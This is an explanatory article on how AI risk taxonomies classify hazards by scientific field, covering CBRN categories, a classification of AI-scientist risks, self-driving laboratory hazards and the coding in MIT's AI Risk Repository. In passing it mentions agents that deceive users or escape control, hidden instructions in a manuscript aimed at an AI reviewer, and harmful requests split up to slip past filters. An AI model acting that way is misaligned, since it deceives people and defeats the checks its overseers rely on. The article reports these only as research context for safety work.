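# How risk taxonomies categorise AI hazards in scientific and technical domains

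## What does it mean to sort AI hazards by scientific field?

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the harms that artificial intelligence might cause into defined categories, following stated rules. Researchers, companies and governments have written many of them in a short time. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 65 such classifications, all but five of which had appeared after 2020. Many sort by the kind of harm, such as loss of privacy or the spread of false information. Others sort at least partly by scientific field, placing a model's possible contribution to a chemical weapon under one heading and to a biological weapon under another. The reason is largely practical, since the dangerous materials of chemistry, biology and nuclear physics differ, as do the specialists who can recognise them and the laws that control them.

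### Hazards, risks and categories

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a bottle of toxic solvent or a faulty instruction to a laboratory robot. A *risk* is the possibility that a hazard leads to harm, judged by how likely and how severe that harm is. The bottle poses little risk in a locked cabinet but more on a bench where a robot arm is moving glassware.

Only eight of the 65 documents on AI risk that Slattery and colleagues collected explicitly defined risk. Six combined the probability of an event with its consequences. One described risk as the impact of uncertainty on objectives, and one used the formula Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, under which a hazard produces no risk if nobody is exposed to it.

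What counts as the hazard is also partly a matter of choice. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces several catastrophes from hazard to harm. In the chain for weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Most chemists would call the agent itself the hazard. Chin starts with the model because its capabilities are *dual use*, meaning they can serve legitimate purposes or cause harm. For example, a model with extensive knowledge of biology can support medical research or help someone develop a weapon. (Export control uses the term more narrowly, for technologies with both civilian and military applications, such as lasers and avionics.) Starting with the model makes hazards harder to sort by field, because a single general-purpose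 model may have both chemical and biological capabilities, while substances fall fairly easily into one category or the other.

For the word *taxonomy* there is a formal definition, which Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) set out in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. A taxonomy T is a set of n dimensions, each with at least two possible characteristics:

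T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension. A dimension is also called a *facet*, an independent question answered about every risk. Slattery and colleagues use three facets to describe causes: entity (did a human or an AI cause the risk?), intent (was the outcome expected?) and timing (did the risk arise before or after deployment?). Each has two main answers plus "Other", which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations.

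*Coding* means assigning a risk to categories. If a person uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, a coder would record the risk as human-caused, intentional and post-deployment. Scientific field can be another facet. A poisoning and a laboratory accident with the same chemical would then share a field but differ in intent.

This literature repeatedly discusses two kinds of AI system, agents and AI scientists. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an *AI agent* as a system that repeatedly takes in information, reasons about what to do next and acts through tools. It might query a database, read the result and then decide to run some code. An *AI scientist* is an agent that carries out steps of research, for example by searching the literature for promising compounds and then booking an experiment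 in an automated laboratory. A model that only produces text can do harm only through a reader who acts on it, but an agent acts directly, so its mistakes can be hazards even when nobody intends harm.

### Three meanings of "domain"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "domain", which papers use in different senses. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) use it for the four parts of the abbreviation *CBRN* (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Slattery and colleagues use it for kinds of harm, such as misinformation or malicious use. Su and colleagues use it for healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure, which are areas where people use AI.

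Using three separate terms avoids confusion. A *scientific field* is a discipline such as chemistry or biology, a *risk area* is a broad kind of harm, and a *sector* is the part of the economy or government where a system is used. If a hospital's drug-design model proposes a molecule that turns out to be toxic, the scientific field is chemistry, the risk area is system failure and the sector is healthcare, and none of these labels can be worked out from the other two.

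CBRN itself is only loosely a list of scientific fields. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, give a short definition of each part:

- Chemical weapons harm through the reaction of toxic chemicals with the body.
- Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins derived from them, to cause disease, death or contamination.
- Radiological weapons harm through ionising radiation or contamination.
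- Nuclear weapons release destructive energy through fission or fusion.

Radiological and nuclear hazards both involve nuclear physics but differ in how they do damage. A plant toxin is a chemical, but it is classed as biological because it comes from a living thing. Some organisations extend CBRN to CBRNE to include explosives.

### Where the categories do their work

Categories of this sort appear in four kinds of instrument, and in each of them somebody makes a decision that depends on the label.

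A *risk database* is a searchable collection of risks or incidents, each labelled according to a taxonomy. One example is the repository maintained by Slattery and colleagues, who expect it to help policymakers draft regulation and shared standards, auditors design audits, companies prepare for risks and academics find gaps in research. A category with few entries may point to a neglected subject, but it may equally reflect the original authors' interests.

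A *threat atlas* is a catalogue of attack techniques or risk types that links each entry to related entries and defences. It suits security teams because its categories help them decide what to defend and how. For example, an entry on memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the stored notes that an agent relies on, would help a team identify the component at risk and the protections worth trying.

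A *safety benchmark* is a set of test tasks with a scoring method. Developers and outside evaluators use its categories to decide what to test and how to report the results. The scientific field can also determine who takes part in a study. The study by Gupta and colleagues measured whether a model helps non-experts plan an attack. Participants in the chemical part needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, while the nuclear part had no minimum.

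A *governance framework* is a law, code, standard or company policy that sets out which risks somebody must assess and what follows from the result. Regulators and company safety teams use these frameworks, and a model's category can greatly affect which requirements apply to it. For example, the US executive order on AI of October 2023, since rescinded, set an interim reporting threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for training a model, but the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023).

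Frameworks are also judged on the hazards they leave out. Microsoft's safety policy tracks three capabilities: offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy and help with CBRN weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policy at 25% for its coverage of known risks, and recommended that Microsoft either monitor persuasion and loss of control or better justify leaving them out.

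### What makes a taxonomy good

Nickerson and colleagues wrote about information systems, years before the current wave of AI taxonomies, but theirs is the standard that later authors cite. Under the formal definition, categories within a facet should be *mutually exclusive*, so that no object fits two of them, and *collectively exhaustive*, so that every object fits one. A useful taxonomy should also be parsimonious, because people struggle to apply a scheme with too many categories. And it should be explanatory, so that someone who learns an object's category learns something about the object without examining it in full. For example, a responder who hears that an incident is radiological knows to bring a radiation detector.

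Nickerson and colleagues want a taxonomy to have enough categories to tell its objects apart, but they concede that this can conflict with keeping it short. They also want it to be extendible when new kinds of object appear. They offer no method for building the best taxonomy and doubt that one exists, since the right categories depend on who will use them and for what. They give the example of computers, which a buyer interested in processing power would classify quite differently from a buyer interested in how people interact with the machine.

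*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a test for AI agents, has nine risk categories for CBRN security. Four name a field (biosecurity, chemical, nuclear and radiological), and the other five name an act or an effect, such as sabotage of CBRN defences or circumvention of arms control. Illegal shipment of a chemical weapon would therefore fit at least three categories, which are chemical risks, proliferation and arms-control circumvention. Arranging the nine labels as two facets, one for field and one for act or effect, would let a coder record both and would give 4 × 5 = 20 combinations without adding labels. The shipment would still fit both proliferation and arms-control circumvention.

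Slattery and colleagues think such faults are general among existing AI risk taxonomies. Measured against the standards of Nickerson and colleagues, they think these taxonomies lack mutual exclusivity, exhaustiveness or parsimony, are static or rest on ad hoc criteria, and tend to describe rather than explain. Slattery and colleagues did not score each taxonomy against each standard, but some of their figures support this judgement. The average document touched on only 8 of the 24 finer categories in their own scheme, none covered all 24, and 25 of the 65 documents gave no detailed account of their method. Taxonomies in computing and business have had the same problem with methods, as Nickerson and colleagues could not identify one in 30 of the 73 papers they examined. They proposed a remedy, but *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers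 were applying it inconsistently.

The repository runs into the same difficulties. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that its risk areas overlap. For example, AI-generated disinformation belongs under both misinformation and malicious use, and coders chose the more relevant of the two. The three causal facets are exclusive and exhaustive only because each has an "Other" category, and 31% of the risks fell into that category for intent. A scheme can therefore be exclusive and exhaustive but still provide little information about many of the risks it covers.

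The verdict does not cover taxonomies concerned only with, say, biological misuse, because Slattery and colleagues left out documents devoted to a single category of risk or a single sector. Such taxonomies might be better or worse built than the general ones.

### Where the CBRN grouping came from

The most common way of dividing AI hazards by science began as a classification of weapons, several decades before AI policy existed. In 1948 the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments had to separate ordinary arms from weapons of mass destruction. *New weapons of mass destruction* (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1979) recounts that the commission defined the latter to include atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The sciences involved had little in common except the scale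 of damage their weapons could cause.

Armed forces took up the same grouping because they had to protect people against all of these weapons, often with the same units and equipment. Their name for it changed with the threat, from "atomic, biological and chemical" to "nuclear, biological and chemical". In the 1990s they added the R in CBRN, for radiological, because of worry about "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material. Manuals were slow to be updated. Army Chemical Review's *Doctrine Update* lists a 2004 US guide to "nuclear, biological, and chemical" reconnaissance that was due to be retitled with the four-part name. The E for explosives was added later, in response to improvised bombs.

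The term CBRN brought with it an assumption of intent. Emergency services treat a CBRN incident as deliberate until they learn otherwise, whereas they treat an industrial spill as a hazardous-materials incident, with different priorities. Chin's analysis of AI risk keeps this assumption and codes CBRN risk as intentional, caused by humans and dependent on a capable model. Filing a hazard under CBRN therefore usually classifies it by intent as well as by field. If an AI scientist accidentally produces a toxic gas, the hazard is chemical but fits poorly in a category designed for attacks.

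The grouping entered AI policy partly for institutional reasons and partly because AI could spread dangerous expertise. The 2023 executive order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and its first example was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons. Microsoft gives similar reasons for its list, citing threats to national security and large-scale risks to public safety.

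The US government already had an office, experts and laws for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, so it would probably have used those categories for AI whether or not they were the best way to divide the subject. President Biden's executive order on AI required the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI could enhance CBRN threats, according to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office produced the resulting report, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. The report warned of attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team*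 (2024), but its guidance was mainly about chemical and biological threats.

President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order's successor of June 2026 instead directs officials to decide which models it covers by their cyber capabilities. By then, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the safety policies of several leading developers included CBRN.

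## How are the risks of AI scientists divided up?

The CBRN categories are based on deliberate harm, so accidents in a laboratory run by an AI agent fit them poorly. Tang, Jin and colleagues proposed a wider classification for AI scientists in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (2024) and published a revised version in *Nature Communications* as *Risks of AI scientists* (2025). Both versions are mainly conceptual. The team did not develop or test specific attacks on existing AI scientists, and it illustrated the categories with invented examples instead of recorded accidents.

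The paper's definition of an AI scientist covers both purely computational research and work with laboratory equipment, so the paper has to classify harms ranging from leaked patient records to explosions.

### Intent, field and impact

Tang and colleagues classify each risk by the user's intent, by scientific field and by its impact on the world outside the agent.

The risks fall into three groups by user intent. With direct malicious intent, the user openly asks for something dangerous. With indirect malicious intent, the user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and combines the results. Unintended consequences come from legitimate work, as when a synthesis produces a toxic by-product. The difference between direct and indirect requests matters for filter design, because a filter that checks one request at a time could block an open request for a weapon but pass every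 part of the same request when it is split up.

Impact also has three categories. Harm to the natural environment includes pollution and ecological disruption, some of it caused by the agent's own energy use and waste. Harm to human health includes psychological effects, such as those caused by inaccurate scientific content. Socioeconomic harm includes job losses and unequal access to scientific advances.

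There are six fields. The table summarises how the preprint defines them and adds the example that its supplement gives for each.

| Field | What it covers | Example | Intent | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Making chemical weapons; creating or releasing hazardous substances in automated experiments | A user asks for a precursor of explosives | Indirect malicious | Natural environment |
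| Biological | Dangerous changes to pathogens; unethical manipulation of genetic material | A user asks the agent to transform a pathogen | Direct malicious | Human health |
| Radiological | Exposure to radioactive materials or mishandling of them; use of them for nuclear weapons | An agent generates by-products that become radioactive waste | Unintended | Natural environment |
| Physical | Robots that malfunction or injure people | A robot arm hurts people while carrying out its task | Unintended | Human health |
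| Informational | Misuse, misinterpretation or leakage of data | A health adviser reveals personal data from its training set | Unintended | Socioeconomic |
| Emerging technology | Unforeseen effects of capable agents using very new technology | An agent uses quantum computing for a cyberattack | Direct malicious | Socioeconomic |

The scheme has three labels for intent, six for field and three for impact, which allows 54 combinations. The examples cover six of these, so 54 is not a count of known risks.

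Some of the six examples fit more than one category. An explosion can kill people as well as damage the natural environment. In the radiological example, the agent makes a false statement about nuclear decay in a teaching simulation. No radioactive material is present, so the informational category would fit at least as well.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They write that their classification "is not mutually exclusive" and give the example of a misinformation campaign about a specific chemical, which is both informational and chemical. By the formal definition of Nickerson and colleagues, the scheme is therefore not strictly a taxonomy. A coder could get round this by choosing several labels per facet, but the number of combinations would grow quickly. A facet with k labels allows 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty selections, so the three facets together would allow

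(2³ − 1) × (2⁶ − 1) × (2³ − 1) = 7 × 63 × 7 = 3,087

possible codings. Totals by field would also stop adding up to the number of risks, since one risk could count under several fields.

The intent facet has a different problem, which is that it describes only the user. *Behavioral Red Teaming*, a paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, points out that most work on automated biological research presumes a malicious human. It examines misalignment instead, where the agent does something harmful that nobody requested. Tang and colleagues have no separate label for this. Their 2025 version discusses deceptive strategies and badly specified training goals under unintended consequences, so an agent that deceives its user gets the same label as one that makes an honest mistake. The causal facets of Slattery and colleagues handle the case better because they record who caused a risk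 separately from whether the outcome was expected, so a coder could mark the deceptive agent as "AI" and "intentional".

### Six labels of different kinds

Only some of the six labels, such as those for chemistry and biology, name a scientific discipline. "Radiological" describes harm from ionising radiation, and the relevant discipline is nuclear physics.

The "Physical" category also describes a way of being harmed, mostly being struck or crushed by a machine, and has little to do with physics. This is presumably why the 2025 version calls it "Physical (Mechanical)". The preprint is inconsistent on this point. The introduction to its supplement lists "nuclear physics" where the main text has physical risks, yet the example headed "Physics" concerns a robot arm in a factory.

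Tang and colleagues describe informational risks as pervasive across all scientific domains. "Emerging technology" describes only how new something is.

The labels describe different things, so one event can correctly receive several of them. If a robot drops a bottle of toxic solvent, the accident has a physical cause but the harm is chemical. If the solvent is newly invented, the accident might also count as emerging technology. As with DTap's CBRN categories, separate facets (here for discipline, way of being harmed and novelty) would remove much of this overlap, but coders would have to answer more questions about each risk.

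### How nanomaterials changed category

The two versions of the paper place nanomaterials in different categories. The preprint gives advanced nanomaterials and quantum computing as its two examples of emerging technology. The journal version lists nanomaterials under chemical risks because they "may have unknown or unpredictable chemical properties", and its definitions no longer mention quantum computing.

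The journal version still includes emerging technology in the list of fields and in a figure caption, but no longer defines it. The other five fields are now defined under two headings. Chemical, biological, radiological and physical risks are grouped as "natural science risks", and informational risks are renamed "information science risks". Counting all the listed fields still gives 54 cells, but counting only the defined ones gives 3 × 5 × 3 = 45.

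Novelty is an unstable basis for a category because it wears off and because every new technology also belongs to some established discipline. The same nanomaterial hazard can now get two labels depending on which version a coder consults, which matters for any risk database that has copied the categories. The new label also still depends on novelty, because nanomaterials count as a chemical risk on the grounds that nobody fully knows how they behave.

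A category for new technology has some value because it gives coders somewhere to put hazards that the designers did not foresee. This fits Nickerson and colleagues' view that taxonomies should be extendible. The category works best as a temporary one, with a rule for when an entry should move to a permanent category, but neither version includes such a rule.

### Sorting by the part that fails

Tang and colleagues also sort the weaknesses of AI scientists by component. They divide an agent into five modules:

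- The base model is a large language model. It can state false facts, reason badly, rely on outdated knowledge or give in to prompts written to get round its safeguards.
- The planning module breaks a task into steps. It can overlook long-term risks, keep retrying a step that will never work or struggle with several goals at once.
- The action module carries out the steps by calling tools. It can pick the wrong tool, or use a tool without adequate supervision.
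- External tools include scientific software and equipment such as robot arms. A wrong command to an arm that handles chemicals could cause a spill.
- The memory and knowledge module stores results and retrieves information. It can lack safety knowledge about a specialised subject, draw on unreliable sources or misread feedback from its surroundings.

This classification into five modules cuts across the six fields. If an agent releases a toxic gas during a synthesis, the field is chemical whatever the cause, but any of several modules could be at fault. The base model may have been wrong about a reagent, or the planning module may have failed to account for a by-product that would build up several steps later. One kind of failure can also cause harm in different fields. Tang and colleagues observe that an agent without enough safety knowledge might overlook radiation leaks when designing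 a nuclear reactor, or toxicity when designing a compound.

The two classifications serve different people. An emergency team needs to know that the gas is toxic and which specialist to call, while the developer needs to know which module failed, and each can do without the other's information.

The modules also overlap. The preprint says that external tools bring vulnerabilities but names none. The journal version adds the robot arm, then says that the difficulty lies in the agent's ability to use its tools, not in the tools themselves. That is hard to distinguish from the misuse of tools listed under the action module. Some entries are not component failures. For example, the action module includes a lack of regulation for how humans and agents interact, which no developer could fix in code.

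*LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate laboratory equipment, uses a shorter division into perception, reasoning and planning. Tang and colleagues have no separate module for perception and put the misreading of surroundings under memory and knowledge. This omission is serious for a robot, which may know every hazard of a liquid and still fail to see a puddle of it on the floor.

Tang and colleagues write that each field requires its own safeguards, but most of their proposals are not specific to a field. They want licences for users, certification for developers, limits on what an agent can do, and simulations that let it predict the results of an experiment before running it. Their plans for testing are more specific to each field. They argue that a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, needs experts in the relevant science as well as in security.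 They also want to test whether a safety measure in one field disrupts work in another. The journal version reports that initial tests on agents for chemical synthesis supported its criteria for red-teaming, and that tests in other fields were still under way.

Benchmarks such as SciMT-Safety examined only whether a model refuses malicious requests. They left out unintended consequences, which account for 18 of the taxonomy's 54 cells and include most laboratory accidents.

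### Giving advice and carrying out the work

These categories do not distinguish an agent that explains an experiment from one that performs it. Tang and colleagues note the difference but do not classify risks by it, and in the chemical and biological examples in their supplement, the agent only gives written answers. Adding the distinction would double the number of combinations of categories from 54 to 108.

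*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, centres on this distinction. It argues that biosecurity debates often conflate "informational assistance" with "executable scientific agency". According to the paper, current agents are increasingly good at long-range planning, coordinating structured tasks and working through robots or software, but they still struggle with the manual skills of a biology laboratory, ambiguous physical feedback and open-ended troubleshooting.

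If that is right, AI helps a group with money and access to automated equipment much more than somebody with no laboratory. The equipment supplies the structured setting in which agents do well, while somebody without a laboratory gains a good adviser but still has to do the difficult manual work. The position paper therefore plays down general fears that chatbots will enable bioterrorism. It puts more emphasis on particular combinations of people and infrastructure, especially well-funded non-state groups, and on some ways of attacking agriculture.

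The idea that automation could replace manual skill is older than current agents. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) suggested that language models would make laboratory robots easier to instruct, and that better robots could remove the need for skills that people learn only by doing. Sandbrink also expected agents to reduce the need for large teams, which are hard to coordinate in secret. That difficulty had held back the Soviet and Iraqi bioweapons programmes.

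People disagree about how much the need for manual skill still protects against misuse. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues that experts' tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down, matters less than many people think. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two relevant results. The leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. A system called BioMARS used AI agents and a two-armed robot to grow cells and transfer them to fresh cultures, with results comparable to manual work.

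Neither result refutes the position paper. The virology test measures answers to questions, which is informational help even when the questions are about practical problems. BioMARS carried out physical work and could detect errors in its own procedure, but cell culture is a fairly standard process and the system had equipment set up for it. According to the position paper, agents should succeed in this kind of structured setting. The BioMARS result suggests that the boundary will move as more laboratory techniques become standard robot tasks, so a category based on what agents can carry out would need regular revision.

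Advice and execution also call for different controls. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, point out that a physical interlock, which stops a machine in unsafe conditions, cannot prevent the release of harmful information. Biosecurity has to cover protocols that an agent could disclose without any robot carrying them out. For execution, the position paper recommends stronger screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and better surveillance for outbreaks. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise proposes that an independent AI overseer screen sequences before they are made in cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote clients. It also notes that users might avoid this screening by sending their requests to unregulated equipment elsewhere.

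### Overlapping hazards in self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots carry them out and the results determine what to try next. These laboratories combine hazards that CBRN specialists, robot engineers and cybersecurity teams normally handle separately.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) first classifies hazards by type of laboratory. Chemical laboratories have thermal, toxic and reactive hazards. Biological laboratories add biosafety and dual-use concerns, and materials and physics laboratories add extreme conditions and radiation. The paper then adds failures that arise from connecting a laboratory's parts. An error by the AI can cause a dangerous movement or reaction, which the paper calls a "cognitive-to-kinetic" cascade. A broken sensor can give the AI false information about the laboratory. Delays and lost messages can cause failures when the equipment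 is spread over several sites.

These cascades can occur in any of the laboratories, so classifying risks by field alone would miss them. The field still affects how bad the outcome is. A faulty temperature reading might spoil a sample in one laboratory and cause a runaway reaction in another.

Laboratory robots add the risk of ordinary accidents with chemical consequences. *PREVENT* (2025), a study of mobile robots in chemistry laboratories, lists spills, broken glassware and contaminated gloves among the hazards. The robots' laser scanners and force sensors cannot detect a small vial or a spill in their path, and a robot may fail to detect that it has dropped something. Its lithium-ion battery can also explode if exposed to fire. A handling error such as dropping a vial could therefore start a chemical fire that causes the battery to explode.

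Cybersecurity incidents are also hard to categorise. If an intruder changes a temperature setting in a laboratory that clients use over the internet, and a reactor overheats and releases toxic vapour, the intrusion is informational, the overheating is an equipment failure and the vapour is a chemical hazard. Tang and colleagues' intent labels also fit poorly here, because the labels describe the user, who did nothing wrong. Information can also leak without an intruder. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for the field, reports that people's interactions with self-driving laboratories and their language-model interfaces have led to the disclosure of personal information.

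One way to divide the hazards is by intent. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a 2025 review of technology and policy, uses *safety* for unintentional harm and *security* for intentional harm. It covers only problems particular to these laboratories, not older concerns about laboratory automation and cloud laboratories. Xu and colleagues instead divide hazards by the harm that a control prevents. They separate equipment safety from biosecurity so that a laboratory cannot present its collision controls as a complete biosecurity policy. Their division is more useful for checking whether protection is complete, because a release of toxic vapour needs ventilation and alarms whether or not it was deliberate.

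Other assessments measure a robot's capabilities rather than its hazards. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* is organised around adaptability, dexterity, perception and task complexity, as *Labference* (2026) summarises it. A high dexterity score shows that a robot can handle delicate glassware, but not whether the contents are hazardous. The framework therefore also calls for documented limits and a formal safety case when robots work unattended or alongside people. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

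### Schemes without scientific fields

Several proposals from 2026 sort risks by something other than scientific field. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for dividing science too coarsely and so missing cross-disciplinary risks and differences between sub-fields and experimental stages. Finer scientific categories would address part of this criticism, but the benchmark instead sorts the hazards of AI in science by kind of problem: unsafe physical experiments, contamination of data and models, damage to research integrity, and agents that drift from their goals or escape control. Fabricated results damage research integrity in much the same way in chemistry as in astronomy, so sorting that hazard by field would add little.

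*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) favours deciding how strictly to govern an AI scientist based on the severity, probability and reversibility of harm, the scale of operation, and the agent's autonomy and access to equipment and sensitive information. Under this approach, a system that summarises papers faces lighter rules than one that can order materials and run experiments. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* focuses on research tasks instead, and recommends that laboratories and journals consider which ones they should not automate.

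Some schemes have a narrower purpose. *BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) sorts the misuse of biological AI scientists by stage, from gathering information to operations after an attack, with 10 tactics and 22 techniques. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) treats risks as failures of auditability, meaning that nobody can independently check what an agent claims or does. One example is a manuscript with hidden instructions that manipulate an AI reviewer. The paper explicitly does not offer this as a complete safety taxonomy, and the approach would be poorly suited to a toxic spill, which can happen even when records are perfect.

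A taxonomy that doesn't sort risks by scientific field can also include risks that the six labels miss. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* divides its discussion into dual-use biosecurity, changes to the norms of open science, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. In recursive self-improvement, the scientific field is AI research itself. Tang and colleagues could file this risk under informational risks, which they define by the handling of data, or under emerging technology, which their later version does not define.

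## How do risk databases and threat atlases file a scientific hazard?

Databases often borrow taxonomies that other people wrote and have to fit them into their own structure. In December 2025, for example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, added Tang and colleagues' classification of AI scientists to the AI Risk Repository, a collection that Slattery and colleagues created. The repository has no categories for scientific fields, so its coders had to decide where to put the classification's chemical, biological and radiological risks.

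### How the MIT repository collects risks

The project began in April 2024 with a search of the academic index Scopus and seven preprint servers. A document qualified for screening if its title, abstract or keywords mentioned AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and a word such as "risk" or "hazard". After adding references, citations and experts' suggestions, Slattery and colleagues had 17,288 documents to consider.

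The team screened fewer than half of the documents, leaving out 9,343. Two reviewers labelled a random sample as relevant or irrelevant, and software used the labels to rank the rest. The reviewers then worked down the ranking until, among other conditions, they had seen 50 irrelevant documents in a row. They nearly missed an important paper this way. The team had picked four key papers in advance as a check, and the software had ranked one of them several thousand places further down. After they switched to a different ranking model, that paper was in the first two results. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

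Since then the repository has grown through expert recommendations. By December 2025, experts had proposed another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified. Experts had also suggested nine of the original 43, so 40 of the current 74 documents were recommended. When the team adds a document, it asks the authors for further suggestions, which probably helps the repository keep up with a fast-moving literature but may also favour work those authors already know.

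Next, the team extracts every category and subcategory of risk from a document into a spreadsheet, one per row, with the page number and the original description. It keeps the authors' wording to avoid reading its own ideas into their work. One reviewer then codes each row and discusses it with the team where necessary.

The journal version, published in *Patterns* in March 2026, counts 1,725 risks from the 74 documents. These are categories that authors proposed, and many describe the same danger in different words. The figures also vary between MIT's pages. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 new risk categories, but the published total rose by only 113, from 1,612 to 1,725. The project's home page gives the new number of risks with the old number of documents, 65.

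The repository accepts only broad classifications. Its original rules excluded documents confined to one location or one sector, and after registering their research plan, Slattery and colleagues added a rule against documents about a single category of risk. That rule would exclude a taxonomy devoted to biological misuse, such as BioVeil MATRIX, regardless of its quality. This is reasonable for a general collection, and Slattery and colleagues advise people with narrow interests to consult specialised taxonomies. But it excludes the documents most likely to divide a scientific field into detailed categories, so a lack of detail about biology in the repository does not mean that no detailed classification exists.

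The paper by Tang and colleagues is a borderline case because it covers one use of AI but several kinds of harm. The December update added it along with eight other documents, including Chin's analysis of catastrophic risks and a taxonomy of risks from AI in robots.

### Seven risk areas and no scientific fields

Coders label each risk in two ways. The first, the causal taxonomy, classifies risks by entity, intent and timing. The second sorts them into seven areas, divided into 24 subdomains.

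Slattery and colleagues based the causal facets on Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI, and the risk areas on a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. They coded a batch of risks, looked at what did not fit, changed the categories and tried again. The Weidinger taxonomy had six areas, none of them scientific. The risks that most often did not fit it concerned system failures, security vulnerabilities, competition between developers and weak governance, so the team added those subjects. Starting from laboratory safety or arms control might have led to quite different categories.

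Without a facet for scientific field, the scheme scatters the hazards of one science across its risk areas. The table gives an invented chemistry example for each one.

| Risk area | Subdomains | A chemical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | A model predicts a drug's side effects less accurately for some groups of patients |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2 | A model leaks a company's unpublished research on a compound |
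| 3. Misinformation | 2 | A model wrongly describes a solvent as harmless |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | A group uses a model in a chemical weapons project |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 2 | A chemist stops checking a model's safety advice |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Automation puts laboratory technicians out of work |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | A robot fails to recognise a bottle and drops it |

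Weapons have the opposite problem, because every kind shares one subdomain, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". Its definition covers malware, lethal autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Of the 65 documents in the 2025 preprint, 57% mentioned a risk of this kind, which made it the third most widely covered subdomain. That figure doesn't show how many discussed biological weapons, or whether some discussed only hacking.

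The subdomain's number also differs between sources. In the *Patterns* paper, weapons and cyberattacks are 4.2, and fraud and scams are 4.3. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the project's website, reverses these numbers. A company that wrote "we have addressed risk 4.2" in a safety report could mean either subdomain, so citing the name is safer.

Slattery and colleagues expect that combining language models with robots will create new risks that span both system safety and human-computer interaction. Self-driving laboratories would be an obvious source of such risks, but coders would have to assign each risk to a single subdomain.

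### Tracing one record

PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes MIT's records, has a page called *Chemical Risks* for one of Tang and colleagues' categories. The definition covers the exploitation of agents to make chemical weapons, the "creation or release of hazardous substances during autonomous chemical experiments", and advanced materials whose chemical properties may be unpredictable. The last part mentions nanomaterials, so the database uses the wording of the journal version.

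The codes describe only the first part. They are:

- entity: human
- intent: intentional
- timing: post-deployment
- risk area: malicious actors and misuse
- subdomain: cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm

These codes suit a person who uses an agent to make a weapon, but not an agent that releases a toxic gas by mistake in a legitimate experiment. That release would be unintentional and perhaps caused by the AI, and would fit better under "lack of capability or robustness" in area 7. MIT's coders used that subdomain for a comparable risk from another document, PromptRiskDB's *Damage to critical infrastructure*, which covers AI failures or malfunctions in transport and power systems.

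The coding also departs from the repository's own rule that a risk that can occur both intentionally and unintentionally should be coded "Other" for intent (Slattery and colleagues). The coder may have treated the weapons clause, which comes first, as the main point of the definition.

The loss affects anyone who uses the filters. If the safety officer of an automated chemistry laboratory searched the database for unintentional risks, or for system failures, neither search would return "Chemical Risks", although its definition includes accidents in automated laboratories. A researcher counting intentional and unintentional risks would count it as entirely intentional. It would fall under the most common combination in the 2025 preprint (human, intentional and post-deployment), which accounted for 18% of all the risks.

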